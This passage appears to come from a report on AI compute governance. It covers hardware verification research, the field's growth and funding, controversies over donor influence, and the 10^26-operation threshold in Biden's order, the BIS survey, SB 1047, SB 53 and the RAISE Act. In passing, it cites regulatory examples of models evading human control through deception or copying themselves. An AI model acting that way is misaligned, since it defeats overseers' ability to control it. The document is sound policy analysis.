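On these ratings, inspectors could visit data centres now and governments could build Shavit's chip directory fairly soon, but the snapshots and transcripts inspectors would use to check what a chip had done still need research. Ansari likewise found that, across the field, governments can already do much of what they need to regulate companies at home, but the methods most needed for a treaty between rivals are the least developed.

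Several researchers have designed hardware to fill this gap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe international uses for add-on processors that would issue receipts for a chip's computation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits across each chip, with each circuit checking separately for permission to operate. An earlier firmware version would be quicker to introduce but easier to attack. Ansari reports that nobody had manufactured either kind of hardware or tested it against physical attacks.

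Ansari expects the most demanding mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including four years for new chips to become widespread. Ansari took the development time from the CNAS researchers, so this estimate does not independently confirm theirs. Their most optimistic schedule would have produced secure chips by July 2025 if work had begun when they published. No prototype existed by then, which may reflect a lack of effort by chipmakers as much as technical difficulty.

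The ratings are Ansari's judgement of published research, and secret work may be further ahead. At least one rating is partly out of date. Ansari marked down secure enclaves because they could not protect work spread over several GPUs, but Nvidia's newer products can.

Ansari also argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but altering the thousands used in a large training run would be impractical, and inspectors could find the damage. This supports Shavit's reliance on random inspections. A greater danger is that a government could insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip of that type.

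Some proposals depend on the least mature mechanisms. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) designed a worldwide "pause button" that would use tamper-proof limits on the operations a chip can perform, but acknowledged that this hardware was not ready. Ansari advises governments to fund the research before they pass laws that depend on it.

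### Tests on real hardware

Ansari found no proof-of-training system that could work at the scale of a frontier run. Researchers have tested simpler methods on real machines, and these may help distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that software trained on records from clusters such as MIT's Supercloud recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. It used measurements that operators can already collect, such as electricity use and network traffic. At that accuracy, a site running 10,000 jobs would produce about 500 errors for inspectors to investigate. Nobody had systematically tested the software against operators trying to disguise their work.

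*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included periods of training hidden inside declared inference. Such sensors do not depend on the chip's firmware, so they might also work on older chips. But the measurements come from a single type of chip in a laboratory, while a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips doing different jobs at once.

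*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes that inspectors record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a cluster. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for all this traffic. This could reveal undeclared training without requiring every chip to save snapshots, but inspectors would still need another way to check whether the declared work complied with the rules.

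## From scattered papers to a research programme, 2021–2024

Before 2021, researchers mostly wrote about chip supply chains, training costs and verifiable claims separately. Over the next three years, they came to treat these subjects as parts of one field, which they called compute governance. Charitable funders paid for teams to work on it, and in 2024 nineteen researchers published a common framework.

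### The research agendas of 2021

*Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) is a list of projects suggested by people at GovAI, meant for junior researchers who were wondering what to work on. Its subjects range from nuclear safety in China to mind-reading technology. Markus Anderljung wrote four of the entries under the heading "Compute Governance ideas".

Anderljung argued that powerful AI systems would probably need massive amounts of compute in the near term, and that compute was easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. Compute takes up space and uses energy, so outsiders can detect it, and its supply chain is very concentrated. Anderljung cited three works in support, two of which were still unpublished.

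The first project was about compute funds, through which governments would give researchers computing time. Anderljung asked why this would be better than giving them money. Governments could buy compute more cheaply in bulk, and university rules might keep academics from buying enough. But academics are rewarded for citations, and hiring another postdoctoral researcher might produce more citations per dollar than running a large experiment, so compute alone would not make universities competitive with companies.

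Another project dealt with cloud companies and chipmakers. Anderljung described an unpublished proposal by Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge for rules that would become stricter as an organisation gained access to more compute. Organisations with large amounts would have to report what they used it for. False reports would be illegal, and a regulator would do spot checks.

Anderljung expected companies to move if only one country had such rules. In early 2021 Amazon's cloud business stopped serving Parler, a social network people had used to organise the storming of the US Capitol, but Parler found another host after only about a month offline. It was also unclear whether regulators should start with cloud companies or hardware companies. Cloud companies can see more of what their customers do, but the largest users of compute often own their chips.

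The third project concerned China's access to chips. CSET had already studied this topic in far more detail than anyone had studied the rest of the field. Anderljung thought the United States should use its power over the supply chain sparingly, at least at first, because most of the benefit would come from mutual dependence and from being able to monitor where chips went, but guessed that American policymakers would find it very hard not to overuse this power and would push China to invest heavily in its own industry. Anderljung also warned that export controls could tie compute governance too closely to national security and make international agreements harder to reach. Sixteen months later, BIS restricted AI chip exports to all Chinese buyers.

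The last project was a study of the compute companies themselves, including how much influence they had on policy.

In September 2021 Lennart Heim published *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of online posts based on about 300 hours of research. Heim, an electrical engineer by training, did the work on a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. One of Heim's two mentors worked at CSET. Most of the series was about measuring and forecasting compute. Using data on 45 systems, Heim estimated that training compute had doubled every 6.2 months between 2012 and mid-2021, close to the 5.7 months that Heim, Sevilla and others found a few months later with more data.

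The third part of *Transformative AI and Compute* presented compute governance as a subfield of AI governance. Heim repeated Anderljung's reasons and added that compute is unusually easy to quantify, whereas there is no simple scale for the quality of data or algorithms. Based on initial research and conversations, Heim also reported that people in the field agreed more about compute than about other parts of AI governance. They broadly wanted to restrict access for less cautious developers, but their agreement did not extend to particular policies. In a footnote, Heim called it somewhat likely that governments would restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly and might classify it as a weapon within the next few decades.

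Heim listed many open questions, including how much of the growth in training compute came from better hardware and how much from higher spending. Researchers did not know because developers rarely published either figure. Heim wanted publishers of AI research to require disclosure of the compute used, and encouraged more people to become experts in AI hardware. Heim also expected publicly funded AI groups to need budgets more like those of high-energy physics, with much more money for equipment. When a reader questioned this, Heim replied that stronger evidence for algorithms as the main driver of progress would be a reason to change that view.

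### A funder's list of policies

By 2023 people in the field had more definite proposals. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, set out measures that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Luke Muehlhauser was in charge of AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Two years earlier Muehlhauser had written that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly help. Three of the twelve ideas were about hardware:

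- Advanced chips should have security features that can verify compliance with export controls and other rules, limit how the chips are used, or shut them down in an emergency. Manufacturers could add many such functions to existing chips through firmware, but features built into the silicon would be harder to tamper with.
- The government should track all chips above a certain capability, such as the limit in the October 2022 export controls, and require a licence to assemble them in large numbers. Otherwise developers could avoid other rules by using undeclared chips.
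- Large computing clusters should have a means of rapid shutdown, such as a power switch that is not connected to any network. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most data centres had none.

Muehlhauser also wanted to require developers to get a licence for frontier models, protect the models from theft and submit them to independent tests. He also suggested controlling exports of the models themselves, perhaps those trained with at least $1 billion worth of compute. At Lohn and Musser's price of $450 per petaflop/s-day, $1 billion would have bought about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly twice the threshold the US government adopted six months later.

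Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas was original or ready to implement, and that any of them might do more harm than good. The list left out controls on hardware exports, about which Muehlhauser had mixed feelings but saw one advantage for AI safety: the controls on chipmaking equipment helped preserve a single supply chain to which governments could later apply safety measures. CSET had wanted to preserve that supply chain mainly to keep China dependent on democracies.

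Muehlhauser also left out a national research cloud because he guessed it would speed up AI research and let more people train dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues had recommended more public computing in 2020 so that academics could check companies' claims. The disagreement comes from prioritizing different risks. A public system could reduce it by offering enough compute to test large models but not to train them.

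### The institutions and their money

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, paid for much of the field's growth. It and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, publish the size of their grants:

- CSET began in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists a further $38.9 million from August 2021. There were smaller donors too, including the Hewlett Foundation, which gave $2 million for research on AI and cybersecurity.
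- RAND, which Matheny has run since 2022, received $5.5 million in April 2023, according to Good Ventures, and $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy that October. Matheny could decide how to spend both gifts. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million more, which went to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.
- GovAI, where Anderljung and Heim worked, received about $13 million between 2020 and February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy, and another $2.8 million in June 2025, according to Good Ventures. About $2.5 million of this was a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy for research and for training people who wanted to enter the field.
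- CNAS received $5.1 million over three years from July 2022, and then $8.3 million for another three. Good Ventures lists the first grant and Good Ventures the second, both for AI policy in general.
- Epoch AI received $2 million in 2022 from Open Philanthropy, then $6.9 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists $4.1 million more in 2025.
- The Institute for Law & AI, which studies the legal side of AI governance, was founded by Christoph Winter as the Legal Priorities Project. It received $170,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy and $75,000 from Open Philanthropy for a summer fellowship.

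These grants come to about $158 million, of which CSET received almost 60%. The total overstates spending on compute governance because all six institutions also work on other subjects. The only grant specifically for compute governance was among the smallest. It was $50,532 from Open Philanthropy to GovAI for a workshop where specialists in chip design, large-model infrastructure and governance discussed how controlling compute could reduce extinction risk.

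The Institute for Law & AI depended much less on these direct grants. Its revenue rose from $1.1 million in 2022 to $7.9 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project*. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, compiled from tax filings, lists almost $5 million in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that passes on other people's donations. The original donors do not appear in the filing.

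Some of the money reached newer groups indirectly. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in October 2023 that IAPS, which had just begun to publish research, got its funding from the think tank Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million the year before to study AI governance.

### The dispute over influence in Washington

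The funding became controversial when Congress began working on AI legislation. The Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit run by Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licences for advanced AI, and the fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI.

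Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that focusing on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Raji also thought licences would entrench the few companies able to meet the conditions, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had links to the funder, Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser sat on its board, though without shares or pay. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to help write laws that could benefit their backers. A few days later, Lazzaro (2023) covered the story in Fortune and described the influence as covert.

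Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not promote particular policies or select people for their views on long-term risk. CSET and RAND said that donors had no control over their conclusions. Open Philanthropy also argued that licensing rules for frontier models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt smaller developers with less dangerous systems.

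That last reply is correct for developers who intend to stay small, but it doesn't answer Raji's concern about competition. A company that wanted to challenge the leaders would need a licence just as its models became good enough to compete. The leading companies also disagreed about licensing, so it was not simply something the whole industry wanted for its own protection. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners".

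A second controversy concerned RAND's part in Executive Order 14110. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order, which DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised. The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later wrote to Matheny to demand details. According to this letter, Politico had found that RAND supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duties, while a RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions.

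The letter is partisan and portrays the order as a plan to censor Americans. But it also points out that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts. RAND clearly had influence, although the order required developers only to report their largest training runs, not to get a licence.

It is harder to judge whether the donor influenced the conclusions of RAND and the other institutions. Bordelon documented grants, personal ties and access to officials, but no case in which Open Philanthropy told an institution what to recommend. Muehlhauser's doubts about public computing also show that the funder and the researchers it supported sometimes disagreed. Still, a donor can affect a debate without giving instructions, because it decides which groups can afford to hire staff and therefore which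 questions get years of work.

The dispute continued after Biden left office. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. The newspaper reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

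### The framework of February 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Girish Sastry and colleagues, brought the field's ideas together. Five of its nineteen authors, including Sastry and Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI. Four more, including Heim and Anderljung, were at GovAI, and most of the rest were at universities.

The survey begins with the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, the three technical inputs from which people produce AI systems. Four properties set compute apart from the other two:

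| Property | Meaning | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Large-scale AI work often needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power | Developers may be able to spread a training run over several smaller sites |
| Excludability | Chips are physical, so it is possible to keep someone from getting them | People who cannot buy chips may rent them through the cloud |
| Quantifiability | People can measure, report and verify amounts of computing power | Counting methods differ, and an owner may give false figures |
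| Supply-chain concentration | A few firms dominate steps such as chip design, EUV lithography and fabrication | Restrictions give the countries they affect a reason to build their own supply chain |

The claim about quantifiability is the least convincing. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring the capacity of a known set of chips is fairly easy, but verifying how a distrustful owner used them is not, as Shavit had shown a year earlier in a list of unsolved problems.

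Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could use these properties to strengthen three capacities. They used the word "policymaker" broadly, so some of the measures could also come from companies, standards bodies or groups of countries. For each capacity they examined four possible mechanisms:

| Capacity | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and what it can do | Estimates from public information about compute; required reports from developers and cloud companies; an international chip registry; monitoring of workloads that protects privacy |
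| Allocation | Influencing which AI systems are built, when and by whom | Compute for beneficial projects; redistribution within and between countries; changing the overall pace of AI progress; a joint international project |
| Enforcement | Making sure that developers comply with rules and standards | Limits on connections between chips; remote enforcement through hardware; training runs that need several parties' approval; digital enforcement of norms |

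Required reporting is the simplest way to increase visibility. A developer would tell the government how much compute it used for training, and a cloud company would report how much its customers used. The government could then compare the two reports and investigate any difference. This comparison would not be possible for a developer that owned its data centre, since no second company would report on it.

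A government could influence allocation by giving compute to projects it considers beneficial, such as safety research or medicine. Public computing programmes in the United States and Britain already do some of this. The government would have to choose which projects to support, and a model developed for one purpose may be useful for others. Slowing AI development overall is a much more drastic form of allocation, because it would also delay beneficial uses.

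For enforcement, chips could be built with a physical limit on how fast they exchange data with each other. Small groups of these chips would still be useful, but a developer could not efficiently combine thousands of them to train one large model. The October 2022 export controls were a partial test of this idea, and DeepSeek still trained a leading model on chips with slowed links. An effective limit would have to be much stricter, which would also make the chips less useful for running large models that need several chips.

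The mechanisms were at very different stages. Governments were already trying out a few, while others needed fundamental research.

### Limits, safeguards and disagreement among the authors

Sastry and colleagues devoted a long part of the survey to the risks and limits of compute governance. Monitoring could violate people's privacy or reveal commercial and strategic secrets. Control over compute could also concentrate power in the hands of whoever held it. Even a well-run system might lose its effect as algorithms and hardware improved, or as companies and countries found ways to evade it. It would also miss specialised models that need little compute but are still dangerous, such as some military models.

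They recommended five safeguards:

- Leave small amounts of compute, and compute for purposes other than AI, out of the rules.
- Develop and use methods of monitoring that protect privacy.
- Restrict compute only when a risk is serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs.
- Review from time to time which technologies the controls cover.
- Give people affected by the controls substantive and procedural protections.

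The first safeguard protects ordinary users and researchers, but it leaves a permanent gap around small models, and better algorithms will widen that gap. The regular reviews could narrow it by lowering the limits, but this would mean regulating many more people.

The survey's authors agreed that compute could be useful for governing AI, but they did not agree that governments should adopt a particular control. They disagreed considerably about which of the twelve mechanisms would be desirable, if any, and thought the details of a policy could decide whether it was good or bad on balance. Being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim.

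### Objections to the programme's assumptions

In the survey, Sastry and colleagues concentrated on deep learning, which needs far more compute than some other methods. They acknowledged that this biased their analysis towards the conclusion that compute is important, and defended the choice by arguing that deep learning dominated AI in practice. It still does, so the bias has not yet caused much trouble, but a successful method that needed little compute would undermine most of the framework.

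The field's history also casts doubt on the idea that compute decides who can build advanced AI. Only a few laboratories led the field even when medium-sized companies could afford training runs. The others must have lacked something else, perhaps skilled staff or unpublished techniques. If so, denying chips to a competitor may matter less than protecting such knowledge. This argument has weakened as training costs have risen, and DeepSeek's complaints about its chip shortage also count against it.

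Other critics object mainly to the regulation that a focus on compute might support. In a comment listed alongside *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, Anderljung replied to critics that governments would need something like licences or advance approval before companies deploy models, and ideally before they train particularly risky ones. Compute governance would help officials find and punish those who did not comply, for example through checks by cloud companies. This was more ambitious than Anderljung's 2021 suggestion that regulation should start with small, clear cases and expand as governments learned more.

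Researchers at one of the field's main institutions have recently put more weight on avoiding early regulation. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter, the founder of the Institute for Law & AI, and Charlie Bullock recommend that the United States avoid overregulation in the short term while strengthening the government. They reject the idea that making AI safer necessarily slows progress, and they prefer policies that would reduce risk without significantly affecting innovation. Neither of them wrote the 2024 survey, so the essay is not a retraction of it. Reporting duties could fit their approach better than a general licensing system would.

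GovAI's agenda has also broadened. Anderljung and von Knebel's *AI Governance Research Ideas (2024)* listed 78 open questions on subjects that included compute, corporate governance, military AI, biosecurity and the structure of the AI market. Sastry and colleagues had already described compute as only part of AI governance, and pointed to an emerging alternative in which developers and regulators directly measure what a model can do.

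## The 10^26 threshold in United States rules, 2023–2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This rule already existed when the 2024 survey of compute governance described required reporting as a way to learn who is building advanced AI. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but California and New York have since put the same threshold into state law.

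### What the order required

The reporting duties applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They must also perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against these uses.

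A company cannot be sure before training whether its model will have such abilities. The order therefore told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied limits to use in the meantime:

| Subject | Limit | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | 10^26 operations in training | 10,000 H100s for nearly eight months at half their peak speed |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins | 10^23 operations in training | 100 H100s for 23 days at half their peak speed |
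| Computing clusters in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed |

The cluster limit did not specify the precision of the numbers. Reaching it would take about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers but only about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, so an owner could have argued that a site between those two sizes was exempt. A cluster at the limit could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days at half its peak speed. A cluster half that size would need about 47 days, and only the model's developer would have to report anything.

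Developers did not need permission to train or release a model, but they had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they kept the weights secure, and the results of red-team tests for dangerous abilities. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, developers had to report only the tests they had chosen to run. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their clusters' locations and computing power.

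### Where the number came from

Public documents show who recommended such thresholds in 2023, but not who wrote 10^26 into the order. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee that April (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), Matheny suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. The testimony's examples of "large" were 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters. If Matheny weighted operations by bit length, as BIS's score for chips does, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations at 16-bit precision, which is close to the order's threshold.

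The number 10^26 appears in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors. They wanted rules for models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and an appendix discusses how a law could define such models. The definition had to be usable before training began, because regulation might cover development as well as release. The appendix explicitly makes no definite recommendation, but one simple option it describes is to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP.

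Anderljung and colleagues argued that compute is a practical measure because it is simple and objective, developers plan its use carefully in advance, and anyone who can pay for so much of it can probably afford to comply. A footnote in their paper gives the compute cost of a 10^26 run as nearly $100 million or more. DeepSeek's figures for its V3 model imply a price of about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, 10^26 operations would cost about $112 million, because they take about 56 million hours on H100 chips running at half their peak speed.

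The paper also suggested 10^26 as the upper limit of an exemption, so that small companies and academics could be certain the rules did not apply to them. Using the threshold this way requires assuming only that models below it are unlikely to be dangerous. Regulators can still decide that many models above it are harmless.

The same appendix described two potential problems. Better algorithms would make models below the threshold more capable each year, so the threshold might have to fall according to a formula tied to benchmark scores, much as American laws adjust dollar amounts for inflation. Someone could also further train a freely available model that was just below the threshold. A possible remedy for this second problem was to put minimal requirements on the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. The order included neither remedy, although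 it required the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly.

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND's Jeff Alstott proposed stricter rules to the Senate in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He suggested a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which he described as several times larger than any previous AI system. Companies above it would have to secure their models against theft and submit to independent assessments before, during and after training. Models that failed could be "held" until the developer fixed the problem. Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips would have to be reported, and their operators would have to check the identity of anyone running a very large computation. Biden's order used the same threshold for models but asked for information instead of imposing the security requirements and safety reviews Alstott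 had proposed.

The 10^26 threshold appears to have been a convenient round number a little above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it arbitrary, which is fair if a threshold is supposed to mark where danger begins. But it was a reasonable choice for a rule meant to give the government early notice of models larger than any yet built.

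### Which models came close

The same paper collected estimates of training compute for leading models of the time:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |

In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the 10^26 threshold, but found that one biological model appeared to exceed the lower threshold for such models. Later that year, Heim and Koessler wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that the American threshold probably still covered no existing general-purpose model. In February 2025, after the order was revoked, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported no known model above 10^26. But while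 the order was in force, companies also had to report planned training, so the rule could apply to them well before they released a model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) described 10^26 as an emerging standard that governments meant to raise over time, so that it would always cover only a few systems. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, expected government testing to begin in earnest with GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2 and Llama 4. He thought the reporting duties could later develop into required risk assessments, data centre audits and official approval of the largest training runs. GPT-5, Claude 4 and Llama 4 came out after Biden's order ended.

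The 10^26 threshold was above the training compute of every known model in 2023. No one has raised it since, and the largest models are now well above it. Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about five times that much compute, and training GPT-6 Astra used nearly ten times as much.

### What the Commerce Department carried out

The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. BIS met the deadline by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later confirmed that it had collected information through the survey. The answers are confidential under the Defense Production Act, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies replied, what they disclosed or whether any official acted on it.

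In September 2024 BIS proposed turning the survey into a permanent system, in a rule published by the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked as follows:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS by email of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had started or planned to start within six months.
2. BIS would send questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
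3. BIS could ask for clarification, normally within seven days, or return incomplete answers for correction within 14.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The BIS proposal would have counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, following the usual rule of thumb, and included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback in "training". It would also have raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre, which could have brought in developers who linked several sites. BIS would have covered biological models in a separate survey.

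The proposed trigger was a training *run* above 10^26 operations, while the order's threshold applied to the compute used to train a *model*. A company that trained a model in several stages might have argued that no single stage exceeded the threshold.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The cost of that work is very small compared with the cost of a training run, so opponents of the rule had to argue mainly about whether the government had the authority to require reporting and what such reporting might lead to.

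Chilson (2024) argued in testimony to a House committee that the order imposed new regulation on developers without authorisation from Congress. The Defense Production Act does let the president require information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS relied on this power, writing that the armed forces and their suppliers would need AI models and that the government therefore had to know whether these were available, reliable and secure against attack. The argument is plausible for a survey, but it fits questions about whether a model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon less well, although BIS presented these too as matters of defence. A duty to adopt particular safeguards would have been much harder to justify under the same power.

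President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). BIS had not finished its rule by then. The survey was the only part of the order's reporting system that had been put into practice.

### Checking the customers of cloud companies

A developer can rent a cluster instead of buying one, and the cloud company may then be the only other party that knows about the training run. In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies adopt "know your customer" checks like those banks use against money laundering. In Ansari's summary of the scheme, a company would find out who the customer was, who ultimately owned it and what it planned to do before renting out very large amounts of compute. The company would also count the customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. It would not have to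 look at the customer's data or code.

With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a warning at the halfway point would come after about 28 million H100-hours. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million hours on comparable chips, far too few to trigger it. A customer could also split the work between several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the total. Egan and Heim's checks would be most useful if the companies shared information, but that raises the problem of commercial secrecy.

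Cloud identity checks in American policy date back at least to January 2021, when Trump, on the last full day of his first term, ordered measures against foreign hackers who rented American servers. Biden's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, ties the new cloud provisions to that order. The new provisions rested on the president's emergency economic powers and covered only foreign customers.

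Biden told the Commerce Department to propose two kinds of rule. One would require American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Until the department found a better test, the rule would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's limit. The other would require foreign resellers of American cloud services to check their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payments and IP addresses.

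The department published a proposal in January 2024 that covered identity checks and reports of foreign training runs, but had not made it final when Biden left office. The order did not impose identity checks, contrary to what Ansari writes. The reporting system never operated, so Ansari's claim that the order showed reporting by cloud companies was feasible goes beyond the evidence. The survey of developers shows only that a government can collect compute reports from a few large companies. BIS's remote access rule of November 2026 covers some foreign cloud customers through chip licences, without using a 10^26 threshold.

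### California's first attempt

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the threshold from Biden's order and attached much stricter duties to it. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered some versions of these models that other developers had fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Operators of large clusters would have had to check customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, much as Egan and Heim had suggested.

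The money test was meant to reassure small companies, but a fixed test of $100 million would also exempt larger and larger models as chips improved, even if the compute limit stayed the same. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year. At that rate, if 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2023, the same sum would buy about 3.3 × 10^26 in 2026.

*When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story published by KSL, gives the main arguments, though it wrongly states the threshold in operations per second. Wiener thought the limit was a clear way to exempt models that had already been tested and found unable to cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, called compute the best measure available. He conceded that it did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he did not accept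 that as a reason to have no rules.

The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model above the threshold. SB 1047 allowed such models if developers took precautions, so his objection was weaker than it would have been against a ban. Horowitz also disputed the assumption that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, made the more practical criticism that developers were getting more out of small models and that widely used products could do a great deal of harm without reaching the threshold.

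Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, he asked whether the law should depend on cost and computation at all, or on a system's actual risks "regardless of these factors". A law based on actual risks would need a way to identify them before a model caused harm, and no test could do that reliably in 2024.

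### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on rules for frontier models. In comments on their draft report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) defended numerical thresholds by comparing them to speed limits. It argued that choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but that governments still need a number and can update it as technology changes.

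Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, which closes the gap that BIS's wording might have left. It drops the test based on training cost and applies its strictest duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test protects start-ups more directly and does not weaken as chips get cheaper. But a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a very large model and face only the lighter duties.

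New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered cheaper models that a developer had trained on a covered model's outputs, a method called distillation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

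| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the strictest duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety framework, reports to a new state office |
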